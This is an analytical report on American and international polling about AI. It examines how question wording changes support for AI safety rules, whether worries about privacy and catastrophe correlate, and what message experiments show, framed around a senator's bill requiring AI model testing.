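*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll on September 24–28. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that almost the same share, 63%, chose "too quickly" in February.

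More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found the same preference.

General unease about AI has been flat for longer. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

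More Americans came to see AI as a priority in 2026. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, when it was level with crime and taxes (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Inflation was far ahead at 61%. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose only from 60% to 66%.

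The share of people who name AI as a top issue depends on how many issues they can choose. In Jain's poll, voters could name only two, and 6% named AI. He reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, or about a third of those who named AI. Rounding makes that fraction imprecise, but most voters who prioritized AI in early June apparently did not expect it to wipe out humanity. They had other reasons, which the poll doesn't identify.

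Navigator's trend is more hopeful for the senator than a fixed 84% would be, because it shows that AI can become a much higher priority for people within a year.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation, tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight of advanced AI. It polled 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in web panels, on June 10 and 11. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across the versions (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

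The 59% came from a question about government experts testing models for national security risks. It included an argument for testing and an argument that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI. The figure was 71% for a bill that would make companies test their models before release, in a question that also included arguments on both sides. The difference may be partly due to who does the testing, but the two descriptions also differ in other ways.

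The 78% came from a choice between "regulatory guardrails" and "no regulation". The guardrails would stop AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control. Under the alternative, users rather than companies would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Unsurprisingly, only 8% chose no regulation.

Support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI varied much more with the alternative offered. The ban got 63% against no regulation and 21% against guardrails, although its description was practically the same both times. Anyone who quotes the 63% as public support for a pause leaves out that the alternative was no regulation.

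Support rises again when questions leave out the opposing argument. The AI Policy Institute's full questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), asks whether people agree or disagree with three statements. In response, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, so such questions usually produce high figures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports similar figures from June, when 89% of adults supported making companies publish their safety-test results and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Verasight's question about publication only named the rule and asked how strongly people supported or opposed it.

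Third Way's 84% is in the same range. Whittaker's memo describes the proposals without quoting the questions, so it is unclear whether voters heard an objection before answering. They would hear many in a real campaign, so the senator should probably plan for support closer to 59% or 71%. Even at 59%, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

Americans' views of AI lean negative under most question wordings. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of general attitudes to AI and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, including 37% in Pew's June survey, and the openly positive share fell to 9%.

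Wording also affects how partisan the subject looks:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will harm personal privacy and data security (Annenberg, June–July) | 74% | 65% | 9 |
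| The most powerful systems need an off switch (AI Policy Institute, June) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Companies must test powerful models before release (AI Policy Institute, June) | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The top row is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21. The parties are far apart on how bad AI is and whether the government has done enough, but close together on particular safety rules. The partisan gap on privacy is closer in size to the gap on safety rules. On this evidence, a privacy argument is less likely than an argument about AI moving too fast to make the testing bill look like a Democratic project.

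But party agreement can disappear when a poll asks people to choose between two approaches. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared AI safety standards, and 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said yes. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

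### Questions that join two subjects

In Gallup's 2025 poll, 80% of respondents backed AI rules when asked a single question about "AI safety and data security". Another 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological competition with other countries.

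The 80% doesn't establish how many people support model testing, as the senator might claim, or data protection, as the colleague with the privacy clause might claim. Respondents could understand the question in two ways. If they chose the rules only when they wanted both kinds, at least 80% want safety rules and at least 80% want data rules. If wanting either was enough, at most 80% want each kind. For example, 75% might want data rules and only 20% safety rules, with 15% wanting both (75 + 20 − 15 = 80). Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind.

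Other polls have the same problem in a milder form. In Navigator's October survey, the top concern about AI was its impact on "safety and security", which 44% put among their top two. Navigator defined this as "cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons, and AI threatening humanity". Third Way's voters ranked scams highly, so scams may account for much of the 44%, and it would be a mistake to quote the figure as fear of catastrophe. The two concerns in Annenberg's "personal privacy and data security" are more closely related, but a person can trust a company to keep hackers out and still object to what the company does with her data.

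The AI Policy Institute's questions on data centres come closest to testing a policy package. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban new ones in their community. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. The guardrails included safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for displaced workers. The package reduced support for a ban, but the worker protections may explain all of that drop or none of it. A conjoint experiment could measure the effect of each rule.

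### Beyond the United States

American attitudes to AI may be unusual. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones. A privacy appeal that persuades Americans might have little effect in a country where most people look forward to AI.

Britain seems closer to the American pattern. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, 74% believed AI would reduce the number of jobs, 59% were concerned about its impact on mental well-being and 57% worried about its effect on personal freedom. Worry about personal freedom is close to worry about surveillance but not the same, since a computer that wrongly refuses someone a loan also limits her freedom. Diffusion also points out that people in Britain encounter AI in pricing algorithms, hiring tools and credit scoring without necessarily calling it AI. Polling only about "AI" may therefore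 miss some of the grievances a campaign could use.

### Why overlap isn't cause

Third Way's two headline figures are that 90% of voters worry about their data and 84% support safety standards for powerful models. If both figures are right, at least 74% of voters must do both (90 + 84 − 100). But any two opinions this popular must overlap at least that much, even if they are unrelated, so the overlap doesn't show that worry about privacy is connected to support for safety standards.

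A relationship would show up only if the voters who worry about their data supported the standards more than the voters who don't. There are too few of the latter. The unworried 10% of a 1,000-person sample is about 100 people, and the margin of error on their answers would be somewhere between seven and ten points. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that worry about privacy *causes* support for testing, because a general dislike of technology companies could produce both. (How far such worries do go together is a separate body of research.)

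Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July. Opposition to new data centres in their own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell slightly, but both changes were small enough to be chance. This is mild evidence against the idea that anger about one AI issue spreads easily to others, though data centres are a local nuisance and may be a poor guide to privacy. Annenberg asked about privacy only in the summer, so its panel can't show whether people who became more worried about their data also came to want more regulation.

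## Whether people who fear one AI harm also fear the others

Researchers ask the same people about several AI harms and check whether those who worry most about one, such as misuse of their data, also worry most about the others, such as runaway AI. In the American surveys that have tried this, they mostly do. This suggests that a senator's leaflet on both data privacy and runaway AI would reach one audience rather than two.

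### Correlation and factor analysis

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of answers go together. It ranges from −1, when high answers to one question always come with low answers to the other, to 1, when the two always rise together.

Suppose four people rate their worries from 0 to 4. On surveillance they answer 1, 2, 3 and 4. On superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically everything, they answer 0, 2, 1 and 3. Their distances from the average are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for surveillance, and −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 for superintelligence. Multiplying each person's two distances and adding the products gives 4. Dividing by 5, which is the sum of the squared distances for either question, gives r = 0.8. (When the two sums of squares differ, the divisor is the square root of their product.)

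The average for superintelligence is a full point lower, but this doesn't affect r, so two harms can rank far apart as worries and still correlate strongly. Here, one answer accounts for 64% of the variation in the other (r squared).

Factor analysis looks for a few unmeasured quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations among answers to many questions. A question's loading is its correlation with a factor. If general unease about AI were the only thing connecting people's answers, and every question had a loading of 0.7 on it, any two questions would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

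### Sixteen worries and one main factor

In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey that the organisation Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. It recruited 403 Americans through its own platform and asked them to rate sixteen worries about AI, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The ratings for every pair of worries correlated positively (average r = 0.48), and one factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

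The correlations and the dominant factor are nearly the same finding. Factor analysts usually rescale each question so that its variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are, equals 1, which gives sixteen questions a total variance of 16. If every pair of questions correlates at r, the first factor has a variance of 1 + 15r, where the 1 is a question's own variance and the 15r comes from its correlations with the other fifteen. With r at 0.48, that is 1 + 15 × 0.48 = 8.2, or 51% of the total. Each of the other fifteen factors would have a variance of 0.52, or about 3%. Travis M. presents the correlations and the dominant factor as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern, but correlations of this size make a dominant factor unavoidable.

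At a typical correlation of 0.48, one worry accounts for only about 23% of the variation in another (0.48 squared), so many people must be alarmed by one harm and fairly calm about another.

AI for authoritarian control, which the survey defined to include pervasive surveillance, ranked third among respondents' concerns, behind misinformation and scams. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth. The gap in concern is smaller than the ranks suggest, because average worry about superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned" and many items in the middle of the list scored too close together to order reliably. Only possible suffering by AI systems scored clearly below everything else. The list had no separate item on companies' use of personal data, so the results measure concern about surveillance more than concern about privacy.

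Conservatives and progressives worried about most of the same things. Only worries about inequality caused by AI (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16) were noticeably weaker among more conservative people. Joining either issue to frontier safety rules risks splitting people by party, while surveillance, scams and job losses look safer. But these correlations are weak, accounting for about 5% and 3% of the variation, and they are with ideology rather than party. The subject may also have become more partisan since the survey, as Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious in later polls from 2026.

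The same survey included a small experiment testing whether more detail changed people's concern. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each worry. The rest also read a longer description with examples, such as facial recognition picking a man out of a stadium crowd in China, or a superintelligence that ends all life on Earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance.

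Travis M. concludes that more vivid detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern, and suggests that people may already have had settled views or been too worried to worry more. The second suggestion is doubtful, because the median participant averaged 2.63 out of a possible 4. The result also doesn't rule out an effect. If the observed rise of 0.14 is within the margin of error, the true rise could be 0.28, more than a quarter of a step on the scale. The long version described all sixteen harms, so the experiment can't show whether details about one, such as surveillance, increase worry about another.

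### From worry to support for rules

An earlier survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), connects worry about AI with what people want done about it. It covered 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023, in the first months of public argument about extinction. Perceived risk was measured as people's average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that it may harm them personally, that it may harm people in the United States, and that it may harm future generations.

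Agreement was lowest for extinction, at 3.86, and highest for harm to future generations, at 5.07. But the four answers were closely correlated, and their first factor explained 76% of the variation. Solving the earlier formula for r (1 + 3r = 0.76 × 4) gives an average correlation of about 0.68. People who found extinction plausible also tended to think AI might hurt them personally.

Bullock and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much support differs between people who differ in one respect but are alike in the others that the model includes. They measured support for slowing AI down with statements about public campaigns and government regulation. Their measure of support for bans covered smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically are from the average:

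| One standard deviation more of | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

On the original seven-point scales, someone who scored 1.62 points higher on perceived risk would score about 0.76 points higher on slowing AI (0.49 × that answer's standard deviation of 1.56) and 0.96 points higher on bans (0.59 × 1.63). Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans.

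The coefficient for trust in government is positive only when the regression controls for trust in AI companies and in AI itself. Without those controls, people who trusted government more supported slowing AI slightly less (r = −0.28 for the one question that asked about trust directly), because they also tend to trust AI companies and AI. The index of government trust also includes two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and the coefficients fall to 0.08 when the single trust question replaces the index.

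A message about police surveillance might make people more afraid of AI but less trusting of the state, and these figures give a rough idea of the danger. If the coefficients were causal, a message that reduced trust in government by one standard deviation would lower support for slowing AI by 0.16. Raising perceived risk by only a third of a standard deviation would offset that (0.33 × 0.49 = 0.16). The survey can't show that the coefficients are causal, and slowing or banning AI is more drastic than testing it.

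The risk index has no privacy item, so the regression can't show whether people who worry about their data also want AI slowed down. A person might agree that AI could harm her because she expects it to leak her medical records or take her job, and her score would be the same either way.

### Groups whose worries move together

An average correlation could conceal different kinds of people, some who worry about everything and others who worry about one harm only. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for such groups in the answers of 5,255 Americans whom Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Respondents rated six worries, namely bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection, and job loss. Three more questions covered excitement, trust and regulation. The method, latent class analysis,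 assumes that the population contains a number of hidden groups, each with its own typical answers, and estimates which groups would best explain the data. Rafe and colleagues settled on four:

| Group | Share of adults | Most common answer on the six worries | Regulation hasn't gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No single answer; about half "not too" or "not at all" concerned | Divided |
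| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about all six | 67% |

In each of the three larger groups, which together make up 89% of adults, the most common answer is the same for all six worries. No group is alarmed about privacy but relaxed about jobs. The answers are scattered only among the AI Ambivalent.

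Rafe and colleagues' results suggest a single scale of concern, although they interpret them as evidence of distinct kinds of people. Three of the groups look like consecutive levels on one scale, which is what an analyst would get by dividing a single dominant factor into groups. The number of groups is also partly a judgement, because the statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried.

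The share of people who want more regulation is 21 points higher among those "very" concerned about their personal information than among those "somewhat" concerned, but only two points higher again among the "extremely" concerned. If these differences between groups are any guide to what happens when one person's worry increases, a privacy message will raise support for regulation most among people who are only mildly concerned. Worry about personal information was also linked more closely to the other five worries (0.35 to 0.45 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) than to views on regulation (0.13). None of the six worries concerned superintelligence or loss of control, so the study can't show whether people who fear those also fear the other harms.

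A German survey did include loss of control. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023 to build a Bayesian network, a diagram that draws an arrow between two variables when one helps to predict the other after taking account of the rest. A computer search chose most of the arrows, within limits the researchers set in advance, such as that opinions about AI can't influence a person's age.

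Interviewers asked everyone who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, to explain why in their own words. Coders sorted the reasons, and the researchers grouped them into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and surveillance (which included misinformation), and effects on society. In the network, the five themes are closely interconnected, with jobs at the centre, but the individual connections are weak. Whether a person mentioned data and surveillance explained 3.2% of the variation in whether they mentioned jobs. Loss of control explained 9.4%, and misuse and weak regulation explained 10.6%.

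These percentages measure how much one answer helps to predict another, whether it makes that answer more or less likely, so they don't establish that the worries go together. A person who gives one reason on the phone may feel no need to give a second, so mentioning jobs could make them less likely to mention data.

The survey's fixed questions are more informative. In the network for the whole sample, 56% of those who strongly agreed that AI will spread more misinformation also strongly agreed that they feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed about misinformation. Here concern about an immediate harm goes with concern about a catastrophic one, although the immediate harm is misinformation, not privacy.

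Fear of losing control was almost unrelated to whether Germans supported having legal requirements, since 90% did and there was little variation to explain. But it was strongly related to dissatisfaction with the EU's planned AI rules. Of those who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed that AI would become uncontrollable. When nearly everyone agrees with a principle, as they do with safety standards in American polls, a worry may mainly affect how strict they want the law to be.

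### One factor or two

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a factor analysis that put existential and immediate risks on different factors. The same data can produce both this result and one dominant factor, although the two seem contradictory.

In an invented example, a survey has three questions about immediate harms and three about catastrophe. Questions of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and questions of different kinds at 0.4. All the correlations are positive, and the first factor has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.6, or 60% of the total of 6. A second factor, which separates the two kinds, has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, or 20%. An analyst following a common rule, which is to keep every factor with a variance above 1, would keep both. Analysts usually then "rotate" the factors, re-expressing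 them so that each question loads mainly on one. The result would be an immediate-harm factor and a catastrophe factor that are distinct but correlated.

The results also depend on which questions are asked. A factor needs several questions to define it, and superintelligence was the only item on Clearer Thinking's list that was squarely about AI ending human life, so the list could hardly have revealed a separate fear of catastrophe even if one exists. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely or how serious different effects of AI would be, rather than how worried people were, and someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it. The single factor isn't peculiar to America. In *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cai, Xu and colleagues gave a questionnaire on AI threats to samples of 654 and 1,483 Chinese adults, and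 one factor again fitted best.

A campaign could use both findings. People who worry more than average about surveillance probably also worry more than average about catastrophe, but the two fears are still partly separate, and a message about one can't replace a message about the other.

### Answering every question alike

People's answers could correlate even if their worries are unrelated, because some people tend to agree with any statement or pick high numbers on any scale.

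A habit of ticking high numbers can't fully explain the answers in the Clearer Thinking survey. If each person had given the same answer to all sixteen questions, every correlation would be 1 and no worry would rank above another. The habit also can't explain why conservatives gave lower ratings to inequality and discrimination in particular.

A mild tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content is harder to rule out. Bullock and colleagues asked people whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a seven-point scale, a consistent person's two answers add up to 8. The average answers were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so people leaned towards agreeing by about 0.15 points per statement. That lean is small, but an average would hide the problem if some people agreed with everything and others with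 nothing. In another check, one factor accounted for 37% of the variation in all the study's main variables, below the 50% that researchers conventionally treat as a warning sign. Bullock and colleagues call such tests suggestive rather than definitive.

The American groups give more reason for doubt. If the four groups fully explained the answers, then within each group, a person's answer to one question would not help predict their answer to another. But answers were still connected in 26 of 36 pairs of questions. These connections were concentrated among questions that shared a format, such as the six worries rated on the same five-point scale. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to the format, though real links between the worries would also produce it.

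People in the Extreme Alarm group also saw phone use by local drivers as a bigger problem than the AI Ambivalent did, by an average of 0.26 points on a three-point scale. Phone use at the wheel has little to do with AI, so part of what looks like a general worry about AI must be something broader, either an anxious outlook or a habit of choosing the strongest answer.

As a rough check, suppose answering style alone made any two questions correlate at 0.15, an invented figure. Removing its effect would lower Clearer Thinking's average correlation from 0.48 to (0.48 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.39, and the first factor would still cover 43% of the variation. Answering style would have to produce a correlation of 0.42 by itself to bring the average down to 0.1. It probably inflates the figures, but it is unlikely to account for most of them.

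### What a correlation leaves open

Even if the worries really do go together, a correlation compares different people at one moment, and several things besides spillover can produce it.

The most likely alternative explanation is that the fears share a common cause. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* and found that four outlooks shaped attitudes to AI: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. If distrust of new technology makes someone dislike both data collection and superintelligence, making them angrier about their data won't change their views on superintelligence.

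Spillover could also run in the opposite direction from the one the senator wants. Someone who comes to fear uncontrolled AI may start to worry about what AI companies do with her messages, which would produce the same correlation.

Two fears can be positively correlated across people even if each person has a finite pool of worry, in which one fear displaces another. Suppose Anna has eight units of worry and Ben has two, and each divides them equally between surveillance and runaway AI. Anna worries more about both, so the two fears are positively correlated. If a news story leads her to move one unit from runaway AI to surveillance, she has five units for surveillance and three for runaway AI. Her fear of runaway AI has fallen, but she still worries more than Ben about each.

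Suppose a typical correlation arose entirely because worry about surveillance causes worry about superintelligence. Raising worry about surveillance by one standard deviation would then raise worry about superintelligence by 0.48 standard deviations, but few leaflets raise worry about surveillance that much. A leaflet that raised it by 0.2 standard deviations would raise worry about superintelligence by about 0.1, which a survey of 403 people would probably miss. To detect an effect that small, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen part of a much larger sample about one harm, then ask everyone about the other.

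## Experiments on messages about AI harms

Several teams have shown randomly assigned groups different messages about AI, but the messages seldom mentioned privacy. Other teams have asked people to pick the most persuasive message from a list, or watched small groups react to a script. Those methods make it harder to tell what caused any change in opinion.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies in 2024, with 10,800 participants, to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody could take part twice.

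In each study, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between groups would come from the headlines' subject, not their tone.

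The first study then asked participants how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they came to think that the question mixed up probability and severity. So the second study asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. The third study asked all three questions.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. So five headlines moved the average reader by about a quarter of a step. The same headlines had a less consistent effect on ratings of immediate harms:

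| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would pass the 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests. After that adjustment, only the 0.18 result in Study 1 passes comfortably.

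The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sign of distraction, and it just misses the significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.051). Study 3 found a rise of 0.11. Its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29, so the true effect there could be a fall of up to about 0.18, but a fall of 0.42 is very unlikely. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each rated only one statement about immediate harms, while Study 3's were all American and rated every statement. Either difference might matter. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

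The 0.18 result instead suggests spillover. People who had read only about extinction also rated AI as more capable of immediate harms, and this increase was about two-thirds as large as the increase in their rating of existential harm. The affect heuristic would produce this pattern. But the effect was weaker in Study 3, and it could not be distinguished from noise on the ten-point scale.

The senator with the testing bill needs to know how reading about an immediate harm affects the way people judge the risk of catastrophe. One of the four groups read only about immediate harms, but the article discusses the effects of the existential headlines and gives no estimate for the reverse. It also doesn't discuss support for AI policies or for a petition on responsible AI development, although the researchers asked about both. The immediate harms it names are ethical problems, bias, misinformation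 and job losses, and it never mentions privacy.

The effect of privacy messages on belief in existential harms may differ from the measured effect of existential-risk messages on belief in immediate harms. Participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, so a privacy message would act on a belief that many people hold only weakly. That belief may be easier to weaken further, but it also has more room to grow.

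### A weak argument beside a strong one

None of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read both kinds of headline, so their studies can't show whether one argument dilutes another. *When Less is More*, a preprint with three studies, tests dilution on topics that include legal reasoning and AI regulation. It compares people who read a strong argument alone with people who read it alongside a weak one.

The first study produced promising evidence that adding a weak argument made the case less persuasive. The second study did not replicate this result. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against the reader's initial position.

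This evidence only weakly supports a rule that campaigners often treat as settled. The better evidence for dilution still comes from outside AI, in Obermaier and Koch's experiments on railways and health checks, where the result depended on how weak the weak arguments were. If the narrower effect in the third study is real, dilution is most likely among people who start out against the proposal, perhaps because a poor argument gives them a reason to dismiss the good one. The averaging model instead predicts more dilution among people who already agree. Supporters of testing far outnumber opponents in the polls, so a dilution effect confined to opponents would lose the senator fairly little support.

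### Whether one harm changes the view of AI as a whole

Economists have found spillover from an immediate harm, though the harm was to the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans one of four short texts or no text. Two texts described how AI can save energy and speed up the move away from fossil fuels, and two described AI's electricity use and emissions. Within each pair, one text quoted a scientist and the other a journalist.

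Participants gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. The negative texts lowered their view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. They also lowered participants' view of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, even though the texts were about energy. Views of AI's effect on participants' own lives and work fell by nearly 6 points each, but these two results don't hold when the analysis leaves out background characteristics such as age and past use of AI. The positive texts had no clear effect on any of the three.

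Bad news about one aspect of AI affected people's general view of it, but good news did not. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may be because the negative text was about AI in general, while the positive text was mostly about energy use in buildings.

The 10.5 points do not necessarily show that concern spilled over to catastrophic risk. A person who learns that AI adds to climate change has a good reason to think AI is worse for humanity without becoming more afraid of losing control of it. A privacy story might lower the same rating, and it would be just as unclear whether fear of catastrophe had also grown.

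The negative texts also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, or under 3% of the length of the scale, from an average of about 42 among people who read nothing. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The texts and the regulation concerned the same harm, so the study supports the claim that reading about a harm makes people somewhat more willing to regulate it, but it didn't measure support for rules on anything else.

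Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. This is useful for writing a leaflet, but it may not hold for partisan figures or heads of AI companies.

An earlier experiment did combine everyday disruption and extinction in one message. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a sentence claiming that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. Nobody read the parts of the sentence separately, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning extinction made the message more persuasive. One sentence may also be too little to change people's views, though the longer descriptions in the Clearer Thinking survey had no clear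 effect on concern.

### Privacy in the FrameWorks tests

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is the only randomised study here with an explicit message about personal data. It comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, and recommends ways to talk about AI's effects on society, especially on poor communities and communities of colour. Its surveys of 7,867 American adults ran between July 2022 and March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT was released.

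Participants either read one short message, shown for at least thirty seconds, or went straight to the questions. In the last of the three surveys, two of the fourteen messages concerned what the FrameWorks Institute calls data autonomy. Both said companies collect and use people's data, often without their full knowledge or consent. One then called for guaranteed rights over personal data, and the other called for the government to protect those rights.

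However, between the complaint and the demand, both messages explained that the data matter because biased data lead to biased results, which harm Black, Brown and low-income communities most. Even the privacy messages therefore combined privacy with bias, so a reader who responded to either one might have been responding to the part about bias.

FrameWorks published charts for the messages behind its recommendations, but not for either data message. This weakly suggests that the data messages didn't do especially well. However, the institute was mainly looking for ways to explain bias, and a message that failed to do that could still make people want a privacy law.

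One of the survey's policy questions asked whether the law should make companies get permission before using people's personal data to train AI, which is nearly the clause that the senator's colleague proposed. Others covered limits on data collection, yearly checks for bias and a federal commission to regulate AI, but none covered tests for dangerous capabilities. FrameWorks combined the answers into one score for policy support, so the average could hide even a strong effect on support for the consent rule.

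FrameWorks published an experiment that bears on how to write a privacy message. It compared two versions of a text about AI "echoing" society. The version about society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.8% compared with people who read nothing, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The version about powerful people's control raised it by 6.5%. This fits the distrust account of spillover, since the second version gives readers somebody to hold responsible. FrameWorks also warns that people tend to blame AI's harms on individual "bad actors", which makes them underestimate the need to regulate the industry. A leaflet about a hacker who steals data might have this effect, while one about a company that reads its customers' messages is less likely to.

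### When justice pushed extinction aside

The FrameWorks Institute's focus groups and interviews had no control group, so they are weaker evidence than its surveys. But they give the clearest sign in this research that talking about present harms can displace fear of catastrophe. In August 2023 the institute held six online discussions with six people each. Participants read accounts of AI in health insurance, policing or child welfare, such as a system that sends more police to Black neighbourhoods because past arrests were concentrated there. The institute reported that the conversation then moved from AI as an existential threat to how to prevent harm.

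The finite pool of attention predicts this change of subject, but a moderator should expect people to talk about policing anyway after reading a text about it. Participants may have been just as afraid of runaway AI after the discussion as before it. FrameWorks doesn't report whether they were, or whether they became less willing to support tests of powerful models.

Another FrameWorks recommendation is more of a threat to campaigners for frontier-risk rules. The institute advises telling people that AI finds patterns in data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". After reading this, participants who had argued that AI could one day take over seemed reassured. The institute treats this as a success, because people who aren't preoccupied with takeover can think about what they can control.

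But the reassurance is based on a mistake about the danger. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developer's control, whether or not they are conscious. If privacy and civil-rights groups adopt the recommended definition, their leaflets could calm the fear that a safety group is trying to raise with its own, even though the groups want many of the same rules.

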